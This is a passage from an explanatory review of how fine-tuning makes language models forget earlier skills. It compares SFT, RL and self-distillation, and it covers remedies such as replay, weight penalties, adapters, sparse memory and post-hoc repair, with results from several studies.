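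In one of their examples, the Qwen model with 80 billion weights was trained on legal data, and its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. Its scores rose by 0.4% on a broad knowledge test and by 0.7% on a test of following instructions. A company that ran only these two standard tests would conclude that the model had forgotten nothing.

Models trained for the same job on the same data can lose different skills. After SFT on legal data, scores for knowledge and basic skills fell by 11.3% in the Gemma models and 4.3% in the Llama models, mostly because of lower scores in mathematics and programming, and held steady in the Qwen models. Scores in other languages fell by up to 29.4% in the Llama models but were largely unaffected in the Gemma models. Instruction-following fell by 13.5% in the Llama models and by less than 3% in the Gemma and Qwen models. The ability to keep track of a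 conversation also fell, by 16.6% in the Llama models and 10.2% in the Gemma models.

The most visible changes were in default behavior. The Llama and Gemma models' answers became more than a third shorter and left out more of the information a good answer would contain. The Qwen models' answers changed much less in both length and completeness.

Some of these changes may be welcome. Bullet points and emojis became rarer, for example, and a lawyer might prefer short answers without them. Thede and colleagues accept that the value of such a change depends on the use. The same caution applies to the largest fall they report, −54.9% for the Gemma models. For that test, they cut off the end of a long prompt, which removed the question, and measured how often a model tried to respond rather than refuse. Asking for the missing question would be more helpful than refusing, but refusing is better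 than inventing an answer.

Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With the same amount of data and the same learning rate, models lost 2.7% on average with this method, compared with 12.7% with SFT.

Thede and colleagues also tested whether the legal subject matter caused the forgetting. They trained the medium-sized models on the same amount of data from Tulu 3, a general collection of instructions and answers. Overall, these models forgot roughly as much as those trained on legal data. They lost less on reworded questions and strict output formats, and more on mathematics, reasoning and the refusal of unsafe requests. Removing the general examples from the legal data also had mixed effects.

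A variety of tasks may protect a model from forgetting more than a variety of subjects does, although neither study tested this directly. This could explain why the legal result seems to conflict with the finding that broader data reduces forgetting. The narrow data in the earlier comparison consisted almost entirely of mathematics or code, while the legal data contained summaries, case analysis and questions about documents, as well as the general examples.

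### The effect of model size

Harmon and colleagues describe earlier studies that disagree on whether larger models forget less. Ramasesh and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger pre-trained networks were more resistant to forgetting, in tests of networks with up to about 100 million weights. But Luo and colleagues (2025) found that among language models with between 1 billion and 7 billion weights, larger ones lost more knowledge and reasoning during fine-tuning, with a fall of about 10% on the knowledge test MMLU.

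In Harmon and colleagues' own results, larger models mostly lost less. The table shows the share of all questions that models based on Qwen 2.5 lost after different kinds of training. The figure in brackets, calculated from their results, is the loss as a share of the questions the model really knew before training.

| Training | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
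| Further pre-training on code | 6.8% (13%) | 7.6% (13%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.4% (9%) |
| Instruction tuning | 8.5% (17%) | 8.2% (14%) | 8.0% (11%) | 6.7% (9%) |
| Instruction tuning after code | 13.0% (27%) | 10.9% (19%) | 8.9% (13%) | 8.4% (12%) |
| Small set of reasoning examples | not tested | 7.7% (12%) | 5.3% (7%) | 3.9% (5%) |

A larger model answers more questions correctly to begin with, so it has more correct answers to lose. In the first row, the loss rises from 6.8% of all questions for the smallest model to 8.0% for the one with 14 billion weights, which makes the larger model look more forgetful. As a share of the questions each model originally answered correctly, however, the loss falls from 13% to 11%. The same effect may explain part of what Luo and colleagues found. Their models were also generally smaller and went through a series of fine-tuning tasks, whereas Harmon and colleagues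 tested finished models that developers had released.

Larger models do not retain every skill better than smaller ones. After instruction tuning, the Qwen model with 3 billion weights lost 6.8% of the general knowledge questions, the model with 14 billion lost 23.4%, and the largest lost 15.3%. The two larger models also lost a greater share of the questions they had answered correctly before tuning.

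Thede and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in models with up to 80 billion weights. Smaller models lost more of their ability to cite sources correctly, and refusals rose sharply mainly in small and medium-sized models. Losses in other languages and in answer length did not vary consistently with size. With only seven models from three families, it is hard to separate the effect of size from differences in how each company built its models. None of the three studies fine-tuned the leading commercial models, so how much those would forget remains uncertain.

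## Why some training methods forget less than others

Two models can reach the same score on a new task but lose very different amounts of what they learned before. In most direct comparisons, RL causes less forgetting than SFT. The best-supported explanation is that RL trains a model on its own answers, which tends to keep it close to the original model.

### Where the training answers come from

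Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. SFT minimizes this loss:

L_SFT = −E[log π(y|x)], where y comes from a fixed set of example answers

Policy-gradient RL, the usual kind for language models, minimizes a very similar one:

L_RL = −E[A(x, y) log π(y|x)], where y comes from the model in training

E means the average over prompts and answers. SFT makes every example answer more likely. RL weights each answer by its advantage A, which is positive if the answer scored better than the model's other attempts at the same prompt and negative if it scored worse. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, computes A for a group of attempts by subtracting the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation.

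Many prompts have more than one good answer. SFT pulls the model towards whichever answers the examples contain, even ones the model would almost never have given, whereas RL can only strengthen answers the model has produced itself.

### Comparing the methods at equal performance

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a request. For each task, they trained some copies with SFT and others with RL, using the same prompts. In mathematics and chemistry, the example answers for SFT came from two other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. RL used only a right-or-wrong reward, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. Six unrelated benchmarks measured forgetting in common sense (two tests), truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following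 and programming.

A method can seem to forget less only because it has learned less. The researchers trained dozens of models with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and compared the best results of each method at the same level of performance on the new task. As the models improved on that task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

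A robot model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can in a simulator and was tested on its earlier skills by opening and closing drawers. Using larger models did little to help. Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights started with better general abilities, but for the same improvement on the chemistry questions, SFT made them lose about as much of their earlier skills as smaller models did.

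### Distance from the base model

The researchers then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one was KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers, and the result is in units called nats. The order matters because KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) usually differ. Under the proposed law, forgetting depends on KL(base ‖ new), averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer could measure this divergence during training without any data from old tasks.

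Testing the law took hundreds of training runs, so Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal built a toy version with a small image network. The network first learned to recognize items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so many answers were equally good. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing. Runs with SFT and RL fell on the same curve, and a quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In the language models, R² was 0.71. Measures of how far the weights had moved fit much less well in the toy test, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

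Two perfect solutions can lie at different distances from the base model. For example, suppose the base model gives a correct answer A with probability 0.6, another correct answer B with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer C with probability 0.2.

| New model | A | B | C | KL(new ‖ base) | KL(base ‖ new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rescaled | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 | infinite |
| Everything on B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 | infinite |
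| Almost rescaled | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Almost everything on B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.49 | 2.74 |

The first two models are always right, but the second has moved seven times as far from the base model by KL(new ‖ base). SFT would produce a model like the second if every example answer happened to be B. KL(base ‖ new) is infinite for both because each assigns zero probability to an answer that the base model sometimes gave. Real language models never reduce a probability to exactly zero, so the last two rows are more realistic. In those rows, both directions of KL agree on which model is closer to the base.

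*RL's Razor* states its law in terms of KL(base ‖ new), although KL(new ‖ base) predicted forgetting almost as well in the toy test, with an R² of 0.93. The paper also proves that, under idealized conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct model closest to the base as measured by KL(new ‖ base). In the example, that is the rescaled model. Neural networks do not generally meet those conditions. Ordinary gradient steps would favor A over B because the model produces A more often, but even a model that always answered A would be only 0.51 nats from the base in KL(new ‖ base).

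If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, SFT should forget very little when its example answers stay close to that model. The researchers tested this directly in the toy network. For each picture, they worked out the correct set of label probabilities with the smallest KL(base ‖ new) and drew the SFT labels from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. In these tests, therefore, the extra forgetting came from the choice of example answers rather than from SFT as a procedure.

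### The dispute over what protects the model

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap but explained it differently in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a Qwen model that can read images on seven question-answering tasks in a row. By the end, scores had fallen from their best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the score fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT but rose slightly to 48.3% with GRPO.

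They argue that RL forgets less because it changes the model selectively. If all attempts at a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and GRPO doesn't update the weights. SFT keeps training the model towards the example answer even when the model has already learned it or has no realistic chance of learning it.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal describe this rival view as the idea that RL forgets less because of negative examples, the wrong answers it makes less likely. They tested this on the chemistry questions with two more methods. One trained the model only on its own correct answers, and the model retained old skills about as well as with GRPO. The other used right and wrong answers from outside the model, which then forgot about as much as with SFT. This is good evidence that negative examples aren't the main cause, but it doesn't rule out selective updates, because training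 on a model's own correct answers also changes nothing when every attempt fails, and its updates average out to zero once every attempt succeeds.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy data. The table shows its results, in percentage points, for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. REINFORCE is a simple RL algorithm that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage, so wrong answers have no effect on training. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

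| New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 | 8.6 | −0.1 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 | 7.5 | −0.8 |

REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little. Many RL systems add a penalty for KL divergence from the base model, but removing it made little difference in most of the tests. Lai and colleagues agree that the penalty isn't the main protection against forgetting, although their training became unstable without it.

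The model's answers have to be fairly recent. In another test, Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from the model before training and used them for SFT. The model still forgot a great deal, even though correct answers from the base model follow the rescaled probabilities that should do the least harm. It saw only a few fixed samples for each prompt, and nothing corrected it once it began to drift. Measurements confirmed that it had moved far from the base model. When the researchers collected new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, the model forgot little or nothing. A developer could therefore get most of the protection without generating new answers at every step.

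### Cases where RL forgets too

Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after SFT and RL, but this doesn't contradict the controlled experiments. The released models they compared had different starting points and training data, and weren't matched for performance on a new task. Careful SFT can also narrow the gap. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces the damage from specialist training while keeping similar performance on the target task. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a smaller learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same target score, even with five times as many passes through the data.

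Controlled experiments in which RL itself causes serious forgetting are more troubling for the simple rule. *CFA* (2026) trained Qwen models that can read images and measured the loss on whichever old benchmark suffered most. A model with 4 billion weights lost at most 2.2% after RL on a navigation task, but between 25.0% and 38.9% after RL on medical questions or puzzles. The navigation task did more damage to models of other sizes. A smaller model lost 40.5% on a counting test after learning it, and a larger one lost between 15.0% and 22.6% on other tests.

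Reporting the worst benchmark makes these losses look larger than reporting an average would. They are still substantial, and neither the task nor the model's size is enough on its own to predict them. RL seems to lower the risk of forgetting without removing it.

### Later tests of the KL law

Chen and colleagues tested the law on their own models and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL(base ‖ new) and forgetting. RL produced the smallest distances and the least forgetting, as the law predicts. But among models trained with SFT, a larger distance did not always mean more forgetting. A small Llama model that learned general knowledge from its own old answers lost 34.6 points at a distance of 39.3, while a copy that learned from a larger model's answers lost 28.9 points at 48.4.

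*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the law on models that learned from documents. After training on invented news articles, KL divergence had weak to moderate positive correlations (0.22 to 0.54) with declines in mathematics and instruction-following performance. After training on biomedical papers, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation was based on only six trained models, so none is strong evidence, but if the law were reliable, the correlations should have been stronger and more consistently positive.

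*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for the exceptions. It proves an upper limit on how much performance on an old task can drop, which depends on how far the model's answers to that task's prompts have moved. Keeping the model's answers close to its earlier ones on the new task protects the old task only if the two tasks' prompts are similar enough.

The two-weight example showed the same thing for a new input that shared no weight with the old item. The toy image network had plenty of overlap, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that training steps with a larger KL shift also tended to point in the direction that raised the loss on clothing. The law is therefore probably most useful for comparing methods on the same task and model, where the overlap is similar. It is less reliable for predicting which of two tasks will cause more forgetting.

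### Learning from examples on the model's own terms

RL needs a way to score answers, and many jobs supply only examples of good work. Self-distillation combines such examples with on-policy data by using one model as both teacher and student. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a version with three steps:

1. The student sees a prompt and writes its own answer.
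2. The teacher, which is the same model with an expert's example added to the prompt, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word of that answer, and each alternative.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In self-distillation, the teacher is the model itself with an example in its prompt. The example improves the teacher's answers, but they stay close to what the model would write without it. On the tool-use task, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of the problems without an example and 100% with one. Measured by KL(new ‖ base), the teacher was 0.68 nats from the base model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). When a single model learned three tasks in a row, self-distillation preserved its performance on earlier tasks, while SFT made it worse at them.

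The method also taught the model new facts from articles about natural disasters in 2025. The model then answered 89% of direct questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%.

Padmanabhan and colleagues use a related method for raw documents. The teacher sees the beginning of a document, and the student, which does not, learns to match the teacher's predictions for a later sentence. The researchers compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, choosing for each the settings that learned most without lowering any of three old skills by more than about five points. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model scored 44.2% on questions about the invented news with their method and 36.3% with fine-tuning. The training text came from the documents rather than the student, so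 keeping predictions close to a suitable teacher's can help even without on-policy data. However, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that on-policy training worked better when both approaches used the same teacher.

Self-distillation took about two and a half times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in the prompt. It did worse than SFT on the chemistry questions with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion.

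Learning from a teacher can also make a model worse. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave teachers the solutions to mathematics problems, and the contest scores of the student models, which reason at length before answering, fell by up to 17% in relative terms. By contrast, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had raised a similar model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, whereas SFT lowered it to 23.5%. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) suggests one reason for such failures. If the KL law holds, a teacher whose style differs from the base model's causes more forgetting than the improvement requires.

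### Recovering behavior after learning company documents

Distillation can also repair a model after ordinary training. In *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines taught Qwen3-8B the contents of internal documents, then tried to restore its ability to follow instructions. The company had the model answer general prompts and used its original version as the teacher.

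| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The repair recovered most of the lost ability without removing the new knowledge, and the score on the documents rose. A company could alternate between the two kinds of training as new documents arrive. But the table covers only one old skill, and the teacher can restore only abilities the original model had.

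Such a quick recovery suggests that much of the lost skill was still in the model but inaccessible. The essay *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* tentatively offers a similar explanation for SFT on another model's answers, which is that this training forces a model into a style of reasoning that it uses badly. A little training to restore the old style, on data unrelated to the tests, recovered most of the lost performance.

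Developers already use on-policy distillation in large models. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialized teacher models, and that Qwen3's developers said the method took about a tenth of the computing time of RL. A teacher model can provide feedback on every word, while RL usually gives a single score for a whole attempt.

### The price of staying close

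A model cannot learn some tasks while staying close to the base model. If the base model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, any model that always answers it correctly must have a KL(new ‖ base) of at least −ln p nats on that prompt. In the earlier example, p was 0.8, so the minimum is 0.22 nats, which the rescaled model achieves. For a prompt that the base model gets right once in a thousand attempts, the minimum is 6.9 nats. RL would also be hard to get started on such a prompt, because a group of 64 attempts would contain a correct answer only about 6% of the time.

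Lai and colleagues' results may include a case of this. On questions about medical pathology images, SFT raised the base model's score from 21.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO raised it only to 41.3%. Rajani, Gema and colleagues, in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, also found that RL brought only minor gains on mathematics problems while doing less damage elsewhere, and concluded that RL amplifies existing abilities while SFT replaces them. This conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since GRPO improved Chen and colleagues' Llama model by 60.4 points on arithmetic puzzles, more than twice as much as SFT did.

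RL may lose its advantage in preserving old skills when a task is far from anything the model already does. Chen and colleagues simulated this using simple probability curves with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Training on the model's own samples moved the second peak to its target and left the first almost unchanged, but it began to damage the first peak as the target was placed further away.

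A model trained with RL can forget solutions even within the task it is practicing. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) followed individual test questions and found some that a model learned to solve and later got wrong again. Self-distillation has a limit similar to that of RL. It can teach a model facts supplied in an example, but Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had difficulty using it to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. A deployed model could therefore use these methods to improve at the parts of a job it sometimes gets right, but it would need outside answers to learn the rest, and learning from those is more likely to displace other skills.

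## Protecting old skills and restoring lost ones

A model that has to learn from outside answers needs some other protection against forgetting. Developers can keep training it on old material, limit how its weights change, or put the new knowledge in separate weights. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods. Training on old material takes the most storage. Limiting weight changes takes less and doesn't slow the finished model. Separate weights take the fewest resources to train, but they accumulate with each new task and slow the model's answers slightly.

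### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into the new training, so that the loss again covers skills the developer wants to keep. Marek and colleagues, whose tiny arithmetic model kept all four of its skills this way, add a second term to the loss:

L_total = L_new + λ L_replay

L_new is the loss on the new task, L_replay is the loss on the old material, and λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. L_replay can measure how well the model predicts the old text. Alternatively, it can penalize the KL divergence between the model's predictions on that text and those of a frozen copy from before the new training.

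Few companies publish their pre-training data, but a language model can write a substitute. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a text. It produced documents much like those used in pre-training, including a report of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty almost eliminated the forgetting, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from the public training data of OLMo 3. Without the KL penalty, replaying the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model then had to learn an unfamiliar body of text as well as Verilog.

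Replay adds computation because the model must also process old material. Marek and colleagues used one replay example for every four new ones by default. Yet replay can save time. Without it, a low learning rate reduces forgetting, but halving an already low rate doubles the number of steps and eventually brings no further benefit. With replay, small models could learn at a high rate and still forget little.

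Replay works poorly in a model with no spare capacity, such as the small one that could not improve its Spanish without losing some of its English. When Marek and colleagues set a fixed target for Spanish, every model reached it with a weak KL penalty but forgot a great deal. With a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily trained models failed to reach it within 100 passes through the data. This could matter in practice because some compact models are trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, rather than the 7 to 20 that would make the best use of the training budget, to make them good and cheap to run. But most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights, so they don't show how close commercial models are to running out of capacity.

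Evidence from larger models supports replay with real data. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, Ibrahim and colleagues continued pre-training models with up to 10 billion weights on new text, replayed a small share of the old text, and raised and then lowered the learning rate again. The resulting models matched models trained from scratch on all the data. However, the new data in such a test is far broader than the data from a single job.

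Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that replay becomes less practical as a model gains experience, because there is more to rehearse. Replay also protects only what the sample contains. Llama's self-generated samples were documents rather than conversations, and the three tests measured knowledge, so the experiment does not show whether the model still followed instructions or refused harmful requests as before. A skill that appears in one document in a million would probably be missing from the sample.

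### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, slows learning on the weights that matter most to old tasks. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, θ*_i is its value after the old task, and F_i is its importance. F_i comes from the Fisher information. It is the squared gradient, with respect to weight i, of the log-probability of the model's answers on the old task, averaged over examples. When the model has learned the old task well, F_i approximates how sharply the old loss curves as the weight changes. In the two-weight example, F is 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, so training with the penalty would end at (1, 2), where the model answers both items correctly.

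The method needs old examples only once, to measure each weight's importance. After that, the developer stores two extra numbers per weight and can delete the examples. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* reports that such penalties tend to fail in harder tests, where new categories keep arriving and the model must choose among all of them without being told which task it faces. The penalties also depend on the choice of old examples. If a weight matters only to a skill that nobody sampled, its F is close to zero and training can change it freely.

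### Slower learning when the loss is high

FINCH, a method from Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, needs no old data at all. It relies on the fact that examples the model gets badly wrong can produce large gradients, which can do a lot of damage in one step. Under standard mathematical assumptions, the researchers prove a limit on that damage:

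ΔL_old ≤ C₁ η √L_new + C₂ η² L_new

η is the learning rate, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. To keep the first term steady, FINCH divides a base learning rate by the square root of a running average of the loss, up to a fixed maximum. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. Standard schedules do roughly the reverse, reaching their highest rate early on, when the loss is still high. Apart from a search for a good base rate, FINCH costs almost nothing extra.

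The researchers compared the method with others on three tasks. The table shows the results for one task, learning facts about invented authors. The columns for old skills give the average change, in percentage points, across two tests of common sense, one of general knowledge and one of following instructions.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, old skills | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, old skills |
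|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT with a small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Equal penalty on moving any weight | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Averaging with the original weights | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Across both models and all three tasks, the losses totaled 61.9 points with ordinary SFT and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of about 93%. These totals subtract gains from losses. For example, the Llama model trained with FINCH lost 4.2 points on one common-sense test and gained 2.2 on the other.

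Further tests of the Qwen model revealed damage that did not show up on the four benchmarks. Its average on those benchmarks rose slightly, but its score for truthfulness fell by 2.6 points. Its Brier score, which measures how badly a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, got worse by 9.1 points. Ordinary SFT did more damage on both measures, lowering truthfulness by 13.9 points and worsening the Brier score by 14.7.

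The mathematical guarantee applies to a simpler training algorithm than the one used in the experiments. Its bound on total forgetting also grows with the number of steps, so a model that never stops learning could still forget a great deal.

### Adapters

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model uses W₀ + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing BA restores the original model exactly. But while BA is active, it affects the answer to every prompt, and the model can forget old skills, much as it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

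Studies disagree about how much LoRA helps. It reduced forgetting somewhat in the FINCH comparison, and Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which it learned less and forgot less. When Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematics, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. This may be partly because LoRA limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but doesn't limit how far it moves or prevent changes in directions that old skills depend on. The training loss doesn't measure old skills, so any of them may get worse.

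### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, where they stored new knowledge. For each token, the model runs four parallel searches and looks up 32 slots in each, so it uses only a small part of the memory. The slots contain trainable weights, so learning a fact could in principle change very few of them.

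Updating every slot that a new fact activates still caused considerable forgetting, because some slots do general work such as handling grammar. The researchers therefore give each slot a score:

score(i) = (share of the current batch's lookups that go to slot i) × log((|B| + 1) / (b_i + 1))

B is a set of 1,000 batches of ordinary pre-training text, and b_i is the number of those batches that use slot i. A slot used by every batch scores zero, since log(1) = 0, while a slot used by none has its share multiplied by about 6.9. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots.

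In one test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, with 500 slots open to change at each step. The table shows how far its score then fell on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of factual knowledge.

| Method | Fall in the NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. It used a different optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes), but it still forgot less when all three used the same one.

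The main drawback is that the model needs a memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to pretrained models. In its tests, sparse updates again taught new facts with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged mathematical reasoning. The tests mostly concern facts, so they are weaker evidence about learning a whole job. If a rare skill is missing from the 1,000 batches of background text, the slots it uses appear unused, so the scoring rule favors overwriting them.

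### Nested Learning

*Nested Learning* (2025), the Google design behind HOPE, separates old and new knowledge throughout the model. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which applies the idea to images, describes such a model as a set of connected learning processes, each compressing its own stream of data into an internal state.

*Nested Learning* compares HOPE's fast and slow memory with ordinary layers and explores how to convert an existing model into a continual learner. For a company, adopting the design means changing the model's architecture, a much bigger step than changing a learning rate. How well the design protects knowledge depends on how slowly the weights that store it change, so nobody has to list the skills worth keeping. But a long enough job could eventually alter even the slow weights, and a skill that the job never uses would get no corrective training.

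### Averaging old and new weights

If a model has already forgotten something, the simplest remedy is to mix its weights with those of the original:

θ_merged = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_new

This kind of merging needs no data or training. Harmon and colleagues tried it on three models with 7 billion weights each and found that it did not reliably reduce forgetting. Adding even a little of the original model made Qwen2.5-Coder perform worse and OpenThinker3 perform much worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still lost some of its correct answers.

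Harmon and colleagues suggest two reasons why merging worked poorly in their experiments. They merged only two models at a time, while earlier successes often combined eight or more, and their models had probably moved further from the original weights. Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a bad one if the loss is high between them. In the FINCH comparison, averaging also preserved old skills less well than ordinary SFT.

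### Removing the weaker changes

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) also use only the original and fine-tuned weights, but they keep some of the changes from fine-tuning and discard others. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original from the fine-tuned version. They then apply singular value decomposition, which splits the difference into patterns and gives each a strength, its singular value. They assume that the few strong patterns carry the new task and that the many weak ones are mostly noise from training. The method deletes every pattern below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength, and adds the rest to the original weights. The repair takes at most three minutes on one GPU for models with 3 or 4 billion weights.

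The researchers fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and gave each of the 14 resulting models nine other tests. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least three points, 55 had risen by at least three, and 41 had changed less. On average, the repair recovered 80.9% of a loss and kept 73.1% of a gain, while the models retained 97.3% of their performance on the task they were fine-tuned on. Averaging the old and new weights worked better than in the other studies, recovering 76.3% of the losses but keeping only 55.8% of the gains.

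The worst loss was in a Qwen model trained on medical questions, whose score on school mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 87.6% of that loss, bringing the score back to about 82%.

The method would remove a useful change along with the noise if that change were spread across many weak patterns. It also does little for LoRA. A rank-16 LoRA has at most 16 patterns with nonzero strength, so the median strength is zero and nothing falls below the threshold.

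### Adding a repair network

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, worked on models fine-tuned with LoRA. Their method leaves the damaged model unchanged and attaches a small side network, which adds a correction to the model's internal signal just before it produces an answer:

h_repaired = h + λ(x) h_side

In this formula, λ(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x. It should be close to 1 for general requests and close to 0 for requests in the model's specialty, to preserve the specialist skill.

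A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network's weights. Its input is a record of how the fine-tuned model's internal signals differ from the original's on 150 general prompts. Repairing a new model takes less than a minute on one GPU, but the developer must first train the hypernetwork on other damaged models made from the same original. These experiments used nine. The side network is only about 0.13% of the model's size, but it runs for every token.

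The researchers report that six repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average score and kept 99.5% of their specialist performance. But the damaged models were already at about 82% of the original average, so the repair recovered roughly 62% of the lost points. The table, calculated partly from the individual test scores, shows that results varied widely around the average. Its last three rows are for a Llama model trained to classify contract clauses.

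| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen models, average of 15 tests | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Three Llama models, average of 15 tests | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |
| Contract model, mathematics (MATH) | 19.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Contract model, programming (HumanEval) | 36.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Contract model, programming (MBPP) | 47.6 | 0.0 | 17.6 |

The contract model forgot badly even though its original weights were frozen. It was only partly repaired, but on some multiple-choice tests, repaired models did much better than the originals. One repaired Qwen model scored 70.4 on a test where the original scored 51.4.

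### Letting the original model answer

Tang, Hua and colleagues tested a remedy called SFT-as-context on their mathematics, programming and nutrition specialists. The specialist answers the question first. The original model then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. The method involves no training and works even without access to the weights, but it requires running two models for every question.

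On average, it kept 92.0% of the specialists' gains and recovered 94.2% of the general abilities they had lost. On nutrition questions, 73.7% of the replies were in the user's language, almost as many as from the original models alone, and the average error in estimating nutrients was only two points higher than the specialists'. It did worst on mathematics questions with strict formatting rules, partly because a small original model often returned a bare answer without the required formatting.

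### What a successful repair shows

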